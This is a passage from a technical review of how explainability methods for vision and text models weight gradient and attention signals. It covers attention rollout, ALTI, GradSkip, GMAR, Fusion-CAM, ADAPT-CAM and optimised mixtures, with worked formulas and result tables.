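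A second control, the "text boosting factor" β, amplifies the gradient signal. If the software multiplies the gradient by β after scaling it, the recommended text strength of 0.8 and β of 0.5 give the gradient a weight of 0.4 and attention a weight of 0.2. The effective text strength is then 0.67, and the gradient has twice the weight of attention instead of four times. In this case, unless the software also clips the result, changing β affects the ranking of patches in the same way as changing the text strength. If the software multiplies by β before min-max scaling, β has no effect.

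Voicu and colleagues report no dataset score to support the choice of 0.8. They give numerical results only for single images and don't compare them across text strengths. In one example, removing the regions highlighted for "crosswalk" lowered the similarity between image and text by 11.8%. Their other measure, negative suppression, couldn't help to choose α even on a large dataset, because its printed formula doesn't include the heatmap. The formula divides the image's similarity to the prompt by its similarity to a contrasting prompt.

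Users who can adjust the coefficient themselves can see which highlighted regions depend on it. A region that stays prominent from 0.2 to 0.8 is less likely to be an artefact of the mixture. However, users may stop at the map that matches what they expected to see. For example, a radiologist who believes that the abnormality is in the left lung may keep adjusting the coefficient until the map highlights the left lung.

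The control would be safer if it displayed a faithfulness score for each setting. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) similarly recommends, for models that use tabular data, letting users choose an attribution method while showing them how accurate each one has proved. No method was best in all conditions of its benchmark. That evidence concerns the choice between whole methods, but the reasoning also applies to a mixing coefficient.

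### What a sweep should report

A reader needs enough information to repeat a sweep and to judge whether the winning value beats simpler choices. The three methods provide very different amounts:

| Information | MATEX | GradSkip | Concept Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values tried | Ranges for two settings | Five values of α | Four values of α |
| Data | A validation set | ImageNet validation images | Example images |
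| Score at each value | No | Yes | Heatmaps only |
| Spread between inputs | No | No | No |
| Equal weights | No | Yes | Heatmaps only |
| Each signal alone | No | No, both endpoints are mixtures | Heatmaps only |

*Show Your Work* (2019), a paper on reporting experiments, offers a useful model for the first two rows. For each text classifier, it lists the range searched for every setting, the number of trials, the search strategy, the best value and its validation score. For one classifier, it gives 50 random trials, a range of 0 to 0.5 for one setting, and a best value of 0.3. The range is important because a best value at the edge of the grid suggests that the search should have gone further.

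A grid of coefficients is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how it scaled the signals. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask studies to state which output they explain, whether they normalise or clip the scores, which random seeds they use and how uncertain the results are. A study of mixing should also report the coefficient, whether it scales the signals before or after mixing them, and whether it computes the scaling constants from each input or from a whole dataset.

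The data for the sweep should be separate from the test data. GradSkip probably used the same data for both, since its scores at α = 0.5 are identical in the sweep and the main comparison. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which combines maps from different layers of one network, measured the sensitivity of one setting on the training split. It selected a value of 1 for everyday photographs and 3 for brain scans, and checked that either value gave the same ranking of methods. This check is useful for any coefficient, and in GradSkip's case it would show that the ranking changes at α = 0.75.

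Averages can hide large differences between inputs. In this invented example, a sweep over two images produces a flat curve:

| | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Image 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The averages suggest that λ doesn't matter, when it matters a great deal for both images.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found this kind of problem in four attribution methods applied to convolutional networks. They varied one setting at a time on 1,735 images, calculated the mean and standard deviation of each image's scores, and then averaged these over images. For localisation error on ordinary classifiers, the typical standard deviation within an image was about half the mean score. The averages over the whole dataset did not reveal this sensitivity. None of the settings they varied was a mixing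 coefficient, but the same procedure would work for one.

The spread missing from the GradSkip results can be roughly estimated from a separate experiment, in which Buratti and colleagues kept only the heads with the most concentrated attention. The score rose by 0.264 on average, with a spread of 0.210. Suppose that this spread is the standard deviation between images, and that the difference between α = 0.5 and α = 0.75 is normally distributed with about half that standard deviation. The average advantage of 0.03 for α = 0.5 would then be very reliable over 5,000 images, but α = 0.5 would give the better map for only about 62% of them. Anyone running a sweep can report this percentage without extra runs.

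A comparison with equal weights shows how much tuning the weights helped. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) includes an equal-weight baseline for a mixture of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, a method that scores feature maps without gradients. A plain sum of the two gave an average confidence drop of 17.96%, or 17.10% after removing noise from the Grad-CAM map. Adding weights reduced the drop to 15.26%, and the full method reduced it to 13.25%. The weights therefore account for roughly two to three points of the nearly five-point improvement.

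Comparing the mixture with the endpoints shows whether mixing helps at all. Each endpoint should be the gradient or attention signal alone, computed as it is in the mixture. If the software changes anything else at an endpoint, as CA-LIG's does when λ alters the weight of the identity matrix, the comparison should include separate runs of the two signals.

### The case for one fixed value

Using the same coefficient for all inputs has practical advantages, even if the best value varies between them. The software doesn't have to compute a coefficient for each new input, and anyone with the same model and settings can reproduce the map. Maps are also easier to compare. If "horrible" scores 0.45 in one review and 0.20 in another, a reader can look for the reason in the gradient and attention signals, because λ is the same in both. The scores are fully comparable only if the scaling constants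 are fixed too.

The main objection to a fixed coefficient is that no single value suits every model. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), which mixes frequency bands instead of gradients and attention, found that the best value ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 across five image classifiers. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* also found that the best settings varied considerably between datasets and models. This evidence is indirect, but the tests of DAP also suggest that the best value depends on the model, since rollout alone did best on the smallest vision transformer and worst on the larger ones. A fixed value also can't be adjusted for inputs on which the gradient saturates.

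In GradSkip's sweep with the mean replacement, moving the coefficient one step from its best value worsened the score by 0.03 or 0.06, and moving it to an endpoint worsened the score by 0.10 or 0.12. If other methods have similar curves, a value near the middle is a sensible default when nobody knows which signal is better. For a new type of model, a small sweep on separate data is worth running before relying on that default, since it takes little compute and would reveal cases like DAP's, where one signal should get all the weight.

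## Coefficients computed from the network's own activity

Several methods calculate a coefficient for each input from the network's activations, gradients or attention weights, whereas a sweep picks one for the whole dataset. The user no longer has to set the coefficient, but the formula involves other choices, which few studies have tested. Many of these coefficients balance attention against the residual connection, one attention head against another, or two maps that contain no attention, rather than a gradient signal against an attention signal.

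### The constant in attention rollout

Rollout has a mixing coefficient in its formula, 0.5W + 0.5I, which gives half the weight to attention and half to the residual connection. Jia and colleagues still used these values in 2026. To see what the constant does, write a for attention's share and multiply two layers:

(aW₂ + (1 − a)I)(aW₁ + (1 − a)I) = a²W₂W₁ + a(1 − a)(W₂ + W₁) + (1 − a)²I

Information that moves through attention in both layers counts as much as information that does so only in the upper layer when a = 0.5, but a quarter as much when a = 0.2. Over twelve layers, the average path passes through attention six times at a = 0.5 and 2.4 times at a = 0.2. In the earlier two-layer example, changing a from 0.5 to 0.2 would halve the score of "horrible", from 0.56 to 0.28.

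The network itself has no such constant. It adds the layer's input to the attention output at full size, so the balance depends on the sizes of the two vectors. *DAVE* (2026), which describes an attribution method for vision transformers, treats the residual connection as an identity matrix added to the layer's whole transformation, including the value and output projections. Rollout drops those projections, which determine the size of the attention output, so it needs an assumption about the balance.

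Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) criticise rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection have equal influence in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They cite measurements on BERT in which attention had a fairly small effect compared with the residual connection. If those measurements are right, rollout exaggerates how much information moves between tokens.

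### ALTI: measuring each token's contribution

Ferrando and colleagues proposed a replacement called ALTI. It uses the fact that a token's output from the attention step, after the residual connection and normalisation, is a sum of vectors, one from each token, plus constant terms. The token's own vector includes the residual. ALTI gives more credit to vectors that lie closer to the output:

dⱼ = ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁

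contribution of token j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dₖ)

Here y is the output, Tⱼ is the vector from token j, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices across layers, as rollout does with attention.

For example, a CLS output of (4, 2) has a size of 6. An older measure by Kobayashi and colleagues uses the ordinary (Euclidean) length of each vector instead of its distance from the output.

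| Token | Vector | Distance from output | ALTI contribution | Share by vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, with residual | (4, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| horrible | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| good | (−1, 0) | 7 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The vector from "good" points away from the output, so ALTI assigns it a contribution of zero, while the length measure still assigns it a positive one. Neither measure needs a constant for the residual connection, because the residual is already included in the CLS vector.

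Ferrando and colleagues tested these measures on BERT by removing the highest-ranked tokens and recording the average drop in confidence, where a larger drop is better.

| Task | Rollout | Vector length | ALTI, Euclidean distance | ALTI | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.223 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.090 | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.308 | 0.214 |
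| Verb agreement | 0.108 | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.315 |

ALTI clearly beats rollout, but on the two film-review tasks most of its advantage comes from measuring distance instead of length. The length measure also adapts the residual's share to each token, and it gained only about 0.06 over rollout on those tasks. On verb agreement, it accounts for more than half of ALTI's improvement. Even that gain doesn't isolate the effect of replacing rollout's constant residual share, because the length measure also includes the value and output projections. A direct test would keep rollout's attention weights and change only the residual's share.

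ALTI adapts to the input, but it leaves out the classifier head, so it gives the same map for "negative" and "positive", as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't give "good" a negative score.

### GradSkip's β

GradSkip brings the class score into the balance between attention and the residual connection. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* starts from relevance scores at the last layer and passes them back towards the input. At each layer, a fraction β of the relevance moves between patches through attention and the rest stays where it is:

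β = Σ|g × O| / (Σ|g × O| + Σ|g × O′|)

O is the block's output, O′ is its input, and g is the gradient of the class score with respect to O. The sums run over all patches and embedding values. Using one gradient for both paths is reasonable because the block adds them, so the same change to either has the same effect on the class score.

The problem is that O already contains O′. For a single patch with input (2, 1) and gradient (1, 2), the residual's term is 2 + 2 = 4. The last column shows the formula with O replaced by only what the block adds.

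| What the block adds | Output | Attention's term | β | β from the addition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 7 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| (−1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

A block that does nothing gets β = 0.5, so half the relevance still passes through attention, although Buratti and colleagues say that such blocks should contribute minimally. A block that removes most of its input gets an even lower β. As printed, β measures whether the embeddings grow or shrink in the directions that matter to the class, not how much the block contributed.

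β also stays near rollout's constant when blocks make small changes. If a block changes every value by at most 10%, β must lie between 0.47 and 0.52. The software may record only what the block adds, which would fix the problem, but the paper defines O as the block's output.

Buratti and colleagues motivate β by noting that a block can leave some patches unchanged while transforming others. However, β is one number per layer, so it can't reflect differences between patches. ALTI captures these differences by computing contributions separately for each token.

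GradSkip also rescales each layer's gradients to a common size before using them, but this step doesn't change the resulting map, apart from rounding. The rescaling multiplies the numerator and denominator of the β formula by the same number, so it cancels. It also cancels in the initial relevance, the head weights and the attention matrix, because GradSkip normalises all of them within a layer.

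Neither of GradSkip's two published sweeps compares β with a fixed 0.5, so its good scores can't show that an adaptive β helps.

### GMAR's head weights

GMAR applies gradients one step earlier, when rollout combines the heads. A head's weight is its share of the total gradient size, measured by the L1 or L2 norm. Because this size doesn't depend on the gradients' signs, a head whose attention lowers the class score can get as much weight as one that raises it. The printed algorithm also uses one set of head weights for every layer, although heads with the same number in different layers have no particular connection.

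GMAR still has a hand-set coefficient for the residual connection, the "residual ratio". *GMAR* doesn't give its value or specify whether the software adds or averages the heads after weighting them. The weights already sum to one, so averaging the 16 weighted heads of a large vision transformer would shrink attention to a sixteenth of its usual size. With a residual ratio of 1, attention would then make up about 6% of each row instead of half.

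The original tests used a large vision transformer fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Average drop is the percentage of confidence lost when the model is given only the highlighted parts of an image, and average increase is the percentage of images on which confidence rises instead.

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion | Deletion |
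|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

GMAR beat rollout on every measure, by a wide margin on average increase and a narrow one on insertion. The choice of norm mattered only for average drop.

The advantage disappeared a year later. In April 2026, the same three researchers used GMAR as a baseline for Decision-Aware Attention Propagation. These are its results beside rollout's on the same 800 ImageNet images:

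| Model | Insertion: rollout | Insertion: GMAR | Deletion: rollout | Deletion: GMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 0.533 | 0.531 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| ViT-S | 0.583 | 0.578 | 0.327 | 0.329 |
| ViT-B | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.397 | 0.396 |
| ViT-L | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.564 | 0.565 |

GMAR's insertion score was slightly lower than rollout's on all four models, and its deletion scores were practically the same. On the class-sensitivity measure that Jo and colleagues used, GMAR scored 0.000 on every model, the same as plain rollout. Their printed formula is 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the maps for two classes. This can't equal zero, because ρ is at most 1. The intended formula is probably (1 − ρ)/2, in which case GMAR's maps for the two classes had a correlation above 0.999.

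The dataset, the fine-tuning and possibly the residual ratio differed between the two studies, so it isn't clear why the later one didn't reproduce the earlier gain. We give more weight to the later result because it is consistent across four models.

### Why head weights can change so little

Take one entry of the attention matrix. Let Aₕ be the attention that head h gives it, Ā the plain average over H heads, and wₕ the head weights, which sum to one. The difference between the weighted and plain averages is:

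Σₕ (wₕ − 1/H)(Aₕ − Ā) = r × v × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the attention across heads, v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and r is the correlation between weights and attention. If any of these is close to zero, the weights have almost no effect.

In the earlier example with two heads, the attention was 0.9 and 0.1 and the weights were 0.8 and 0.2. This gives s = 0.4, v = 0.6 and r = 1, so the average moves by 0.24, from 0.50 to 0.74. A base-size vision transformer has 12 heads per layer. If a head's gradient size is unrelated to whether it attends to this patch, r is typically about 1/√11, or 0.30. If the weights also vary by 20% around their mean and the heads' attention varies by 50%, the entry changes by 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 3% of its value. Each final score also adds up very many paths through the layers, which tends to average out such changes.

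This would also explain the class sensitivity of 0.000. Two classes have different gradients, but if each set of weights moves the map by only a few percent, the ranking of patches hardly changes. *GMAR* describes notable differences between head weights within a layer, but by this calculation the differences must be large, and must favour heads that attend to the same places, to change the map noticeably.

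Head weights can matter when they are more extreme. Buratti and colleagues found a gain of 0.264 when they kept only the quarter of heads with the most concentrated attention. The next quarter gave a gain of 0.057, and the other two lowered the score by 0.025 and 0.091. Keeping a quarter of the heads corresponds to v = 1.7, more than eight times the value in the example, and it selects heads by where they attend. GMAR's weights may be too even to matter, which Jo and colleagues could check by reporting the spread of the weights.

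### Agreement between two maps

Another approach computes the coefficient from how well two maps agree. *Fusion-CAM* does this pixel by pixel, merging Grad-CAM with the gradient-free Score-CAM. Its published tests use convolutional networks, and neither map is an attention signal, so it offers only indirect evidence for combining gradient and attention explanations.

Fusion-CAM first removes the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM map. It then weights each map by the confidence the model keeps when it sees the image through that map, minus its confidence on a black image. The weighted sum of the two is an intermediate map. After weighting this map and the Score-CAM map by their own confidence gains, Fusion-CAM compares their values L₁ and L₂ at each pixel:

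S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|

fused value = S × max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) × (L₁ + L₂)/2

The stated aim is to take the maximum where the maps agree and the average where they conflict. Write d for the difference |L₁ − L₂|. The maximum equals the average plus d/2, so the formula simplifies to:

fused value = average + d(1 − d)/2

The bonus is zero when the maps agree perfectly and largest, at 0.125, when they differ by 0.5.

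| L₁ | L₂ | Average | Bonus | Fused value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.000 | 0.700 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.080 | 0.780 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

The pixel with values of 0.9 and 0.4 ranks above the one with a value of 0.7 in both maps, even though its average is lower. The mixing coefficient for the larger value is 1 − d/2, which falls from 1 to 0.5 as the disagreement d grows. So the rule adapts to every pixel, but it doesn't reward agreement in the way its description suggests.

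The similarity also depends on scale. If both confidence gains are 0.2, a pixel that one map scores at its maximum and the other at zero could have values of 0.2 and 0. S is then 0.8, which counts as strong agreement. The two maps aren't independent either, because the intermediate map already contains Score-CAM.

In the ablation described earlier, the pixel rule accounted for the last two points of the fall in average drop and raised the average increase from 38.55% to 42.25%. The rule was not compared with a plain average or maximum of the same two maps. The fused value is never below the average, so unless the software rescales the map afterwards, the rule lets more of the image through, which alone could improve both measures. Results were mixed on insertion and deletion, which depend only on the ranking of pixels. Fusion-CAM had the best insertion score on ImageNet (67.12, against 64.90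 for Score-CAM), but Grad-CAM had a better deletion score (18.23 against 19.26).

A rule that did reward agreement would instead risk amplifying errors that the maps share. Suppose two maps each wrongly highlight 20% of the background. If their errors are independent, they agree on only 4% of the background, so requiring agreement removes most of the errors. If they make the same errors, they agree on all 20%, and the rule makes those errors more prominent. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM are likely to share errors because they build their maps from the same feature maps.

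Gradient and attention signals can also agree for unrelated reasons. In the review "good service, horrible food", saturation may leave "horrible" with almost no gradient, while last-layer attention falls on "food". Both signals then give a low score to the word that decided the prediction, and their agreement makes that score look reliable.

### Coefficients that set their own scale

A method from November 2026 comes closer to testing whether adapting to each input helps. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, introduced ADAPT-CAM, which combines two gradient statistics and uses no attention. For each feature map, E is the sum of squared gradients, and Q measures how quickly the gradient changes, weighted by the map's activations. A feature map with a rapidly changing gradient gets less weight:

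weight = (E / (E + cQ))ᵖ

ADAPT-CAM computes both c and p for each image. The coefficient c is a geometric mean of E/Q over the feature maps, weighted toward those with larger E. The exponent p is closer to 1 when a few feature maps hold most of the gradient energy.

For example, suppose two feature maps have E = 8 and E = 2, and both have Q = 4. The ratios E/Q are 2 and 0.5, the maps' shares of the energy are 0.8 and 0.2, and c is 2^0.8 × 0.5^0.2 = 1.52. With p = 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 0.50.

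Multiplying every Q by ten divides c by ten and leaves the weights unchanged. This avoids a problem in CA-LIG, where the effect of λ depends on the size of the attention gradients. A similar calculation could make gradient and attention signals contribute equally for each input, but it would still assume that equal contributions are right. In ADAPT-CAM, a feature map with the average ratio has E = cQ, and Sahar and colleagues didn't test 2c or c/2.

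They did compare the computed values with fixed ones, on 250 ImageNet images and DenseNet-121, a convolutional network:

| Setting | Insertion | Deletion | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 (Q ignored) | 0.624 | 0.162 | 17.48% |
| c = 1 | 0.651 | 0.128 | 15.40% |
| p = 0.1 | 0.645 | 0.142 | 14.25% |
| p = 1 | 0.664 | 0.125 | 12.57% |
| Both computed for each image | 0.674 | 0.106 | 10.92% |

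The computed values did better on every measure, but the fixed values they were compared with were far from the typical computed ones. In a separate analysis of 200 images, c averaged 0.13 on this network, and a few large values probably raised that average. The exponent p averaged 0.785 with a standard deviation of 0.007, so a fixed p of 0.785 would almost certainly have done as well. The ablation shows that 0.785 is better than 0.1 or 1, but it gives little evidence on whether adapting p to each image helps.

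Differences between networks were much larger. The average p was 0.68 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.40 on DINOv2 and 0.33 on ViT-B/16, which are both vision transformers. In this setting, using one value of p per network might give most of the benefit.

### Separating the formula from the adaptation

Each of these rules replaces one hand-set number and keeps other choices fixed:

| Method | Computed for each input | Fixed by design | Comparison with a constant |
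|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Nothing | Equal shares for attention and residual | – |
| ALTI | Contribution of each token in each layer | Distance measure, clipping at zero | Beats rollout, but also replaces the attention weights |
| GradSkip | β for each layer | Use of the block's full output, one β for all patches | None |
| GMAR | Head weights | Gradient size without sign, residual ratio | Beats equal weights in 2025, not in 2026 |
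| Fusion-CAM | Weight of each map, share at each pixel | Similarity formula, 10% threshold | Plain sum only |
| ADAPT-CAM | c and p | Equal balance at the average ratio | Constants far from the typical values |

A better comparison would use the average of the computed coefficients as the constant. For GradSkip, this means running the method once, averaging each layer's β over a separate set of images, and running it again with those averages. If the scores match, the formula has found a good constant and adapting it to each image adds nothing. Another useful control gives each image the coefficient computed for a different image. This keeps the same spread of values but breaks their connection to the input, so any drop in the score measures how much that connection contributed.

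## Coefficients optimised or learned from data

Some methods choose the mixing weights that score best on a measure of explanation quality, or learn them from texts in which annotators have marked the important words. The weights therefore depend on the chosen measure or the labels. A formula such as GradSkip's β, by contrast, computes a coefficient without checking whether it produces a good map. Most of the experiments so far mix gradient-based maps with each other, without attention.

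### Optimising for stability

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposed three criteria for an explanation: low sensitivity to small changes in the input, high faithfulness, and low complexity, which means concentrating on a few features.

They then looked for the convex combination of two maps with the lowest average sensitivity, where w is the weight of the first map. They proved that:

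sensitivity of the mixture ≤ w × sensitivity of map 1 + (1 − w) × sensitivity of map 2

The right-hand side is lowest when the more stable map gets all the weight, and Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the best w is always 0 or 1. This doesn't follow, because the right-hand side is only an upper limit. Suppose a small change to the input shifts the scores of two tokens by (3, 0) in the first map and (0, 1) in the second, so the maps' sensitivities are 3 and 1. With w = 0.1, the mixture shifts by (0.3, 0.9), a distance of 0.95. This is less than the second map's 1, so adding a little of the less stable map makes the result more stable.

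Bhatt and colleagues measure an explanation's complexity by the entropy of its scores' absolute values after dividing them by their total. If two maps have no negative scores and each adds up to one, the entropy of a mixture is never below that of the simpler map, so choosing the coefficient that minimises complexity would always select a single map. A mixture of signed maps can be less complex than either map because their scores can cancel. For example, averaging (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) gives (0.5, 0), which has the lowest possible complexity.

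Bhatt and colleagues measured faithfulness but did not optimise it, describing it as "hard to codify and even harder to aggregate". They replaced groups of features with baseline values and correlated the change in output with the sum of the features' scores. One test used a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records, with groups of 20 features. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients had the highest correlation of six methods (0.68) and the plain gradient had the lowest (0.28). With the average feature value as the baseline, the plain gradient had the highest (0.63). Weights optimised with one baseline could therefore favour a map that is less faithful under the other.

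### Rewarding agreement

Mahlau and Nolde borrowed formulas from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings in few trials. They didn't use it to search for weights. They took the rules that it uses to rank candidate settings and applied them to pixels. The most successful was the upper confidence bound:

pixel score = mean over maps + ε × standard deviation over maps

A negative ε lowers the scores of pixels on which the maps disagree. With only two maps, the standard deviation is half the difference between their scores, so the rule gives the larger score a weight of (1 + ε)/2. At ε = −0.5, which Mahlau and Nolde used in their main comparison, the larger score gets a weight of 0.25 and the smaller gets 0.75. A pixel with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then gets a combined score of 0.3, less than the 0.4 given to a pixel that scores 0.4 in both maps. The rule therefore does favour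 agreement, as Fusion-CAM's formula was meant to, but it shares that formula's weakness when both maps make the same mistake.

They tuned ε on ImageNet and reused it on traffic signs, with seven maps in each case. The insertion score rose from 0.381 for a plain average to 0.390 on ImageNet, and from 0.674 to 0.680 on traffic signs. Deletion scores hardly changed. But with few maps, the plain average did better than the upper confidence bound, so these results offer little support for using the rule on just two signals.

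Their ablation also shows that a weak map can make an equally weighted average worse. They added maps in order of quality, starting with the best. The insertion score fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh maps, and the deletion score was best with only two maps.

### The best weight for two signals

If quality is a squared error, a short formula gives the best weight. It needs a set of tests that compare each map with the model's behaviour. For example, we can remove a word and compare its score in the map with the fall in the class score. Write e₁ for the gradient signal's error on a test and e₂ for the attention signal's error, and define three averages over all the tests:

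M11 = average of e₁², M22 = average of e₂², M12 = average of e₁e₂

The error of the fused map is λe₁ + (1 − λ)e₂, so its average square is:

Q(λ) = λ²M11 + 2λ(1 − λ)M12 + (1 − λ)²M22

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

best λ = (M22 − M12) / (M11 + M22 − 2M12)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best convex combination sets λ to the nearer endpoint. The denominator is the average of (e₁ − e₂)², so it is zero only when the two signals give the same prediction on every test, in which case λ makes no difference.

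These examples all have M11 = 4 and M22 = 1, so the attention signal is more accurate:

| M12 | Best λ | Error of the best mixture | Error at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With M12 = 0, the best mixture has an error of 0.8, lower than either signal alone, but no mixture improves on the better signal when M12 = 1. In general, some mixture has a lower error than both signals exactly when M12 is smaller than both M11 and M22. A less accurate signal can therefore still help if its errors are different enough from the other signal's.

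Equal weights need a stronger condition. When M12 = 0, the equal mixture beats the better signal only if the worse signal's squared error is less than three times the better signal's. In the second row it is four times as large, and the equal mixture has a squared error of 1.25, compared with 1.00 for attention alone.

The three averages depend on how we run the tests. Take the review "good service, horrible food" again, with its gradient scores of −0.40, 0.00, 0.50 and 0.10 and attention scores of 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20. Suppose that we remove three words in turn:

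| Removed word | Fall in class score | Gradient's error | Attention's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| horrible | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| food | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

This gives M11 = 0.020, M22 = 0.097 and M12 = −0.027, so the best λ is 0.73. Now suppose we replace "good" with a neutral word instead of deleting it, and the class score rises by 0.45 instead of 0.20. The gradient's error for "good" becomes 0.05 and attention's becomes 0.75. The formula now gives 1.07, so the best λ is 1, even though the review and the two maps are the same as before.

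The same formula can be used for stability if e₁ and e₂ are the changes in each map after a small change to the input. For gradient and attention signals, though, the resulting mixture could be useless. If we treat the sensitivities that Nishankar and colleagues measured (1.939 for Grad-CAM and 0.090 for rollout) as the typical sizes of uncorrelated changes, the most stable mixture gives Grad-CAM a weight of about 0.002. The map would be almost pure rollout, which localises poorly.

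### Optimal weights for each image

Decker and colleagues solve this problem for any number of maps, separately for each image. Their main measure of faithfulness is infidelity. They blur a random 20% of the image, add up the map's scores in that area, and compare the total with the fall in the class score:

infidelity = average of (sum of scores in the area − fall in class score)²

They also use average sensitivity, with squared distances. Both depend on the sizes of the scores, so they avoid the step-function problem of measures that use only the ranking. The procedure is:

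1. Compute all the maps for the image.
2. Run 50 random perturbations and record each map's error on each one.
3. Average the products of the errors to get a matrix M, whose entries for two maps are M11, M22 and M12.
4. Find the non-negative weights ω, adding up to one, that minimise ωᵀMω.

The last step is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves without getting stuck in a local minimum.

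Their first theorem states how much a mixture gains. For two signals, it becomes:

Q(λ) = λM11 + (1 − λ)M22 − λ(1 − λ)(M11 + M22 − 2M12)

The subtracted term is never negative and grows with the difference between the signals' predictions, so a mixture is at least as good as the weighted average of its parts. It can still be worse than its best part, as with the equal mixtures in the last three rows of the earlier table. The optimal weights avoid this on the perturbations used to compute them, because giving one map all the weight is among the options searched.

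A second theorem covers new perturbations. With m perturbations, k maps and probability at least 1 − δ, the extra error from estimating the weights is at most:

C × √(4 ln(16k/δ) / m)

Quadrupling the number of perturbations, m, halves this limit. But in the proof, C is at least five times the largest possible squared error. With seven maps, 50 perturbations and 95% confidence, the limit is therefore at least 3.9 times that error, so it guarantees nothing. The limit would be useful only with more than 770 perturbations, and the evidence for using 50 comes from the experiments.

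Those experiments used 500 ImageNet images and 200 new perturbations per image. The table compares the best of seven individual methods, their plain average, and their combination using weights optimised for infidelity. The correlation is Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness measure, and higher is better.

| Model | Infidelity: best single | Infidelity: average | Infidelity: optimised | Correlation: best single | Correlation: average | Correlation: optimised |
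|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.481 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.311 | 0.237 | 0.372 |
| SwinT (transformer) | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.227 | 0.213 | 0.275 |

On all five models, the optimised weights lowered infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single method, while equal weights did slightly worse than that method. The gains also held on ResNet18 when Decker and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros or the image mean instead of blurring them. This is good evidence that optimised weights can improve on equal weights.

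It is less clear how much of the gain comes from mixing. The best single method is fixed across all images, whereas the optimised weights can favour a different method for each image. A fairer comparison would use the same 50 perturbations to pick one method per image. If that did nearly as well as the optimised weights, most of the gain would come from choosing a method for each image, not from mixing.

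The improvement also didn't carry over to every test of faithfulness. A removal test on ResNet18 deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the change in the model's score (lower is better). The weights optimised for infidelity averaged −9.50, slightly worse than the plain average (−9.57) and the best single method (−9.84). The weights optimised for stability did best, at −10.37, probably because the two most stable individual methods on this network were also the two best on the removal test. Rollout is highly stable but localises poorly, which suggests that optimising for stability might not work as well for a mixture that includes attention.

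By default, Decker and colleagues minimise the sum of infidelity and sensitivity, after scaling the two matrices to the same size. This scored −10.25 on the removal test and is a sensible compromise. However, the user still has to set a coefficient by hand to decide how much each criterion counts.

Differences in scale between the maps can also distort the weights. Because the weights must add up to one, they can't shrink a map whose scores are all too large. If blurring an area lowers the class score by 0.1, and the gradient and attention maps predict drops of 1.0 and 0.3, attention has the smaller error even if its pattern is random. Decker and colleagues normalise infidelity as the metric's original software does, but their printed objective for the weights omits that step.

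The best weights vary widely between images, but this variation may have little effect on the error. If M11 = 1 and M12 = 0.95, the best λ is 0.67 when M22 = 1.05 and 0 when M22 = 0.95. A small inaccuracy in estimating M22 can therefore change λ a lot, but using λ = 0.5 in the second case would raise the error by only about 1%. Decker and colleagues could test whether the variation matters by comparing their weights with one fixed set optimised over many images.

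One experiment combined six versions of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered images. Versions that highlight fewer regions got more weight when the object was small, which suggests that the weights depend on the image.

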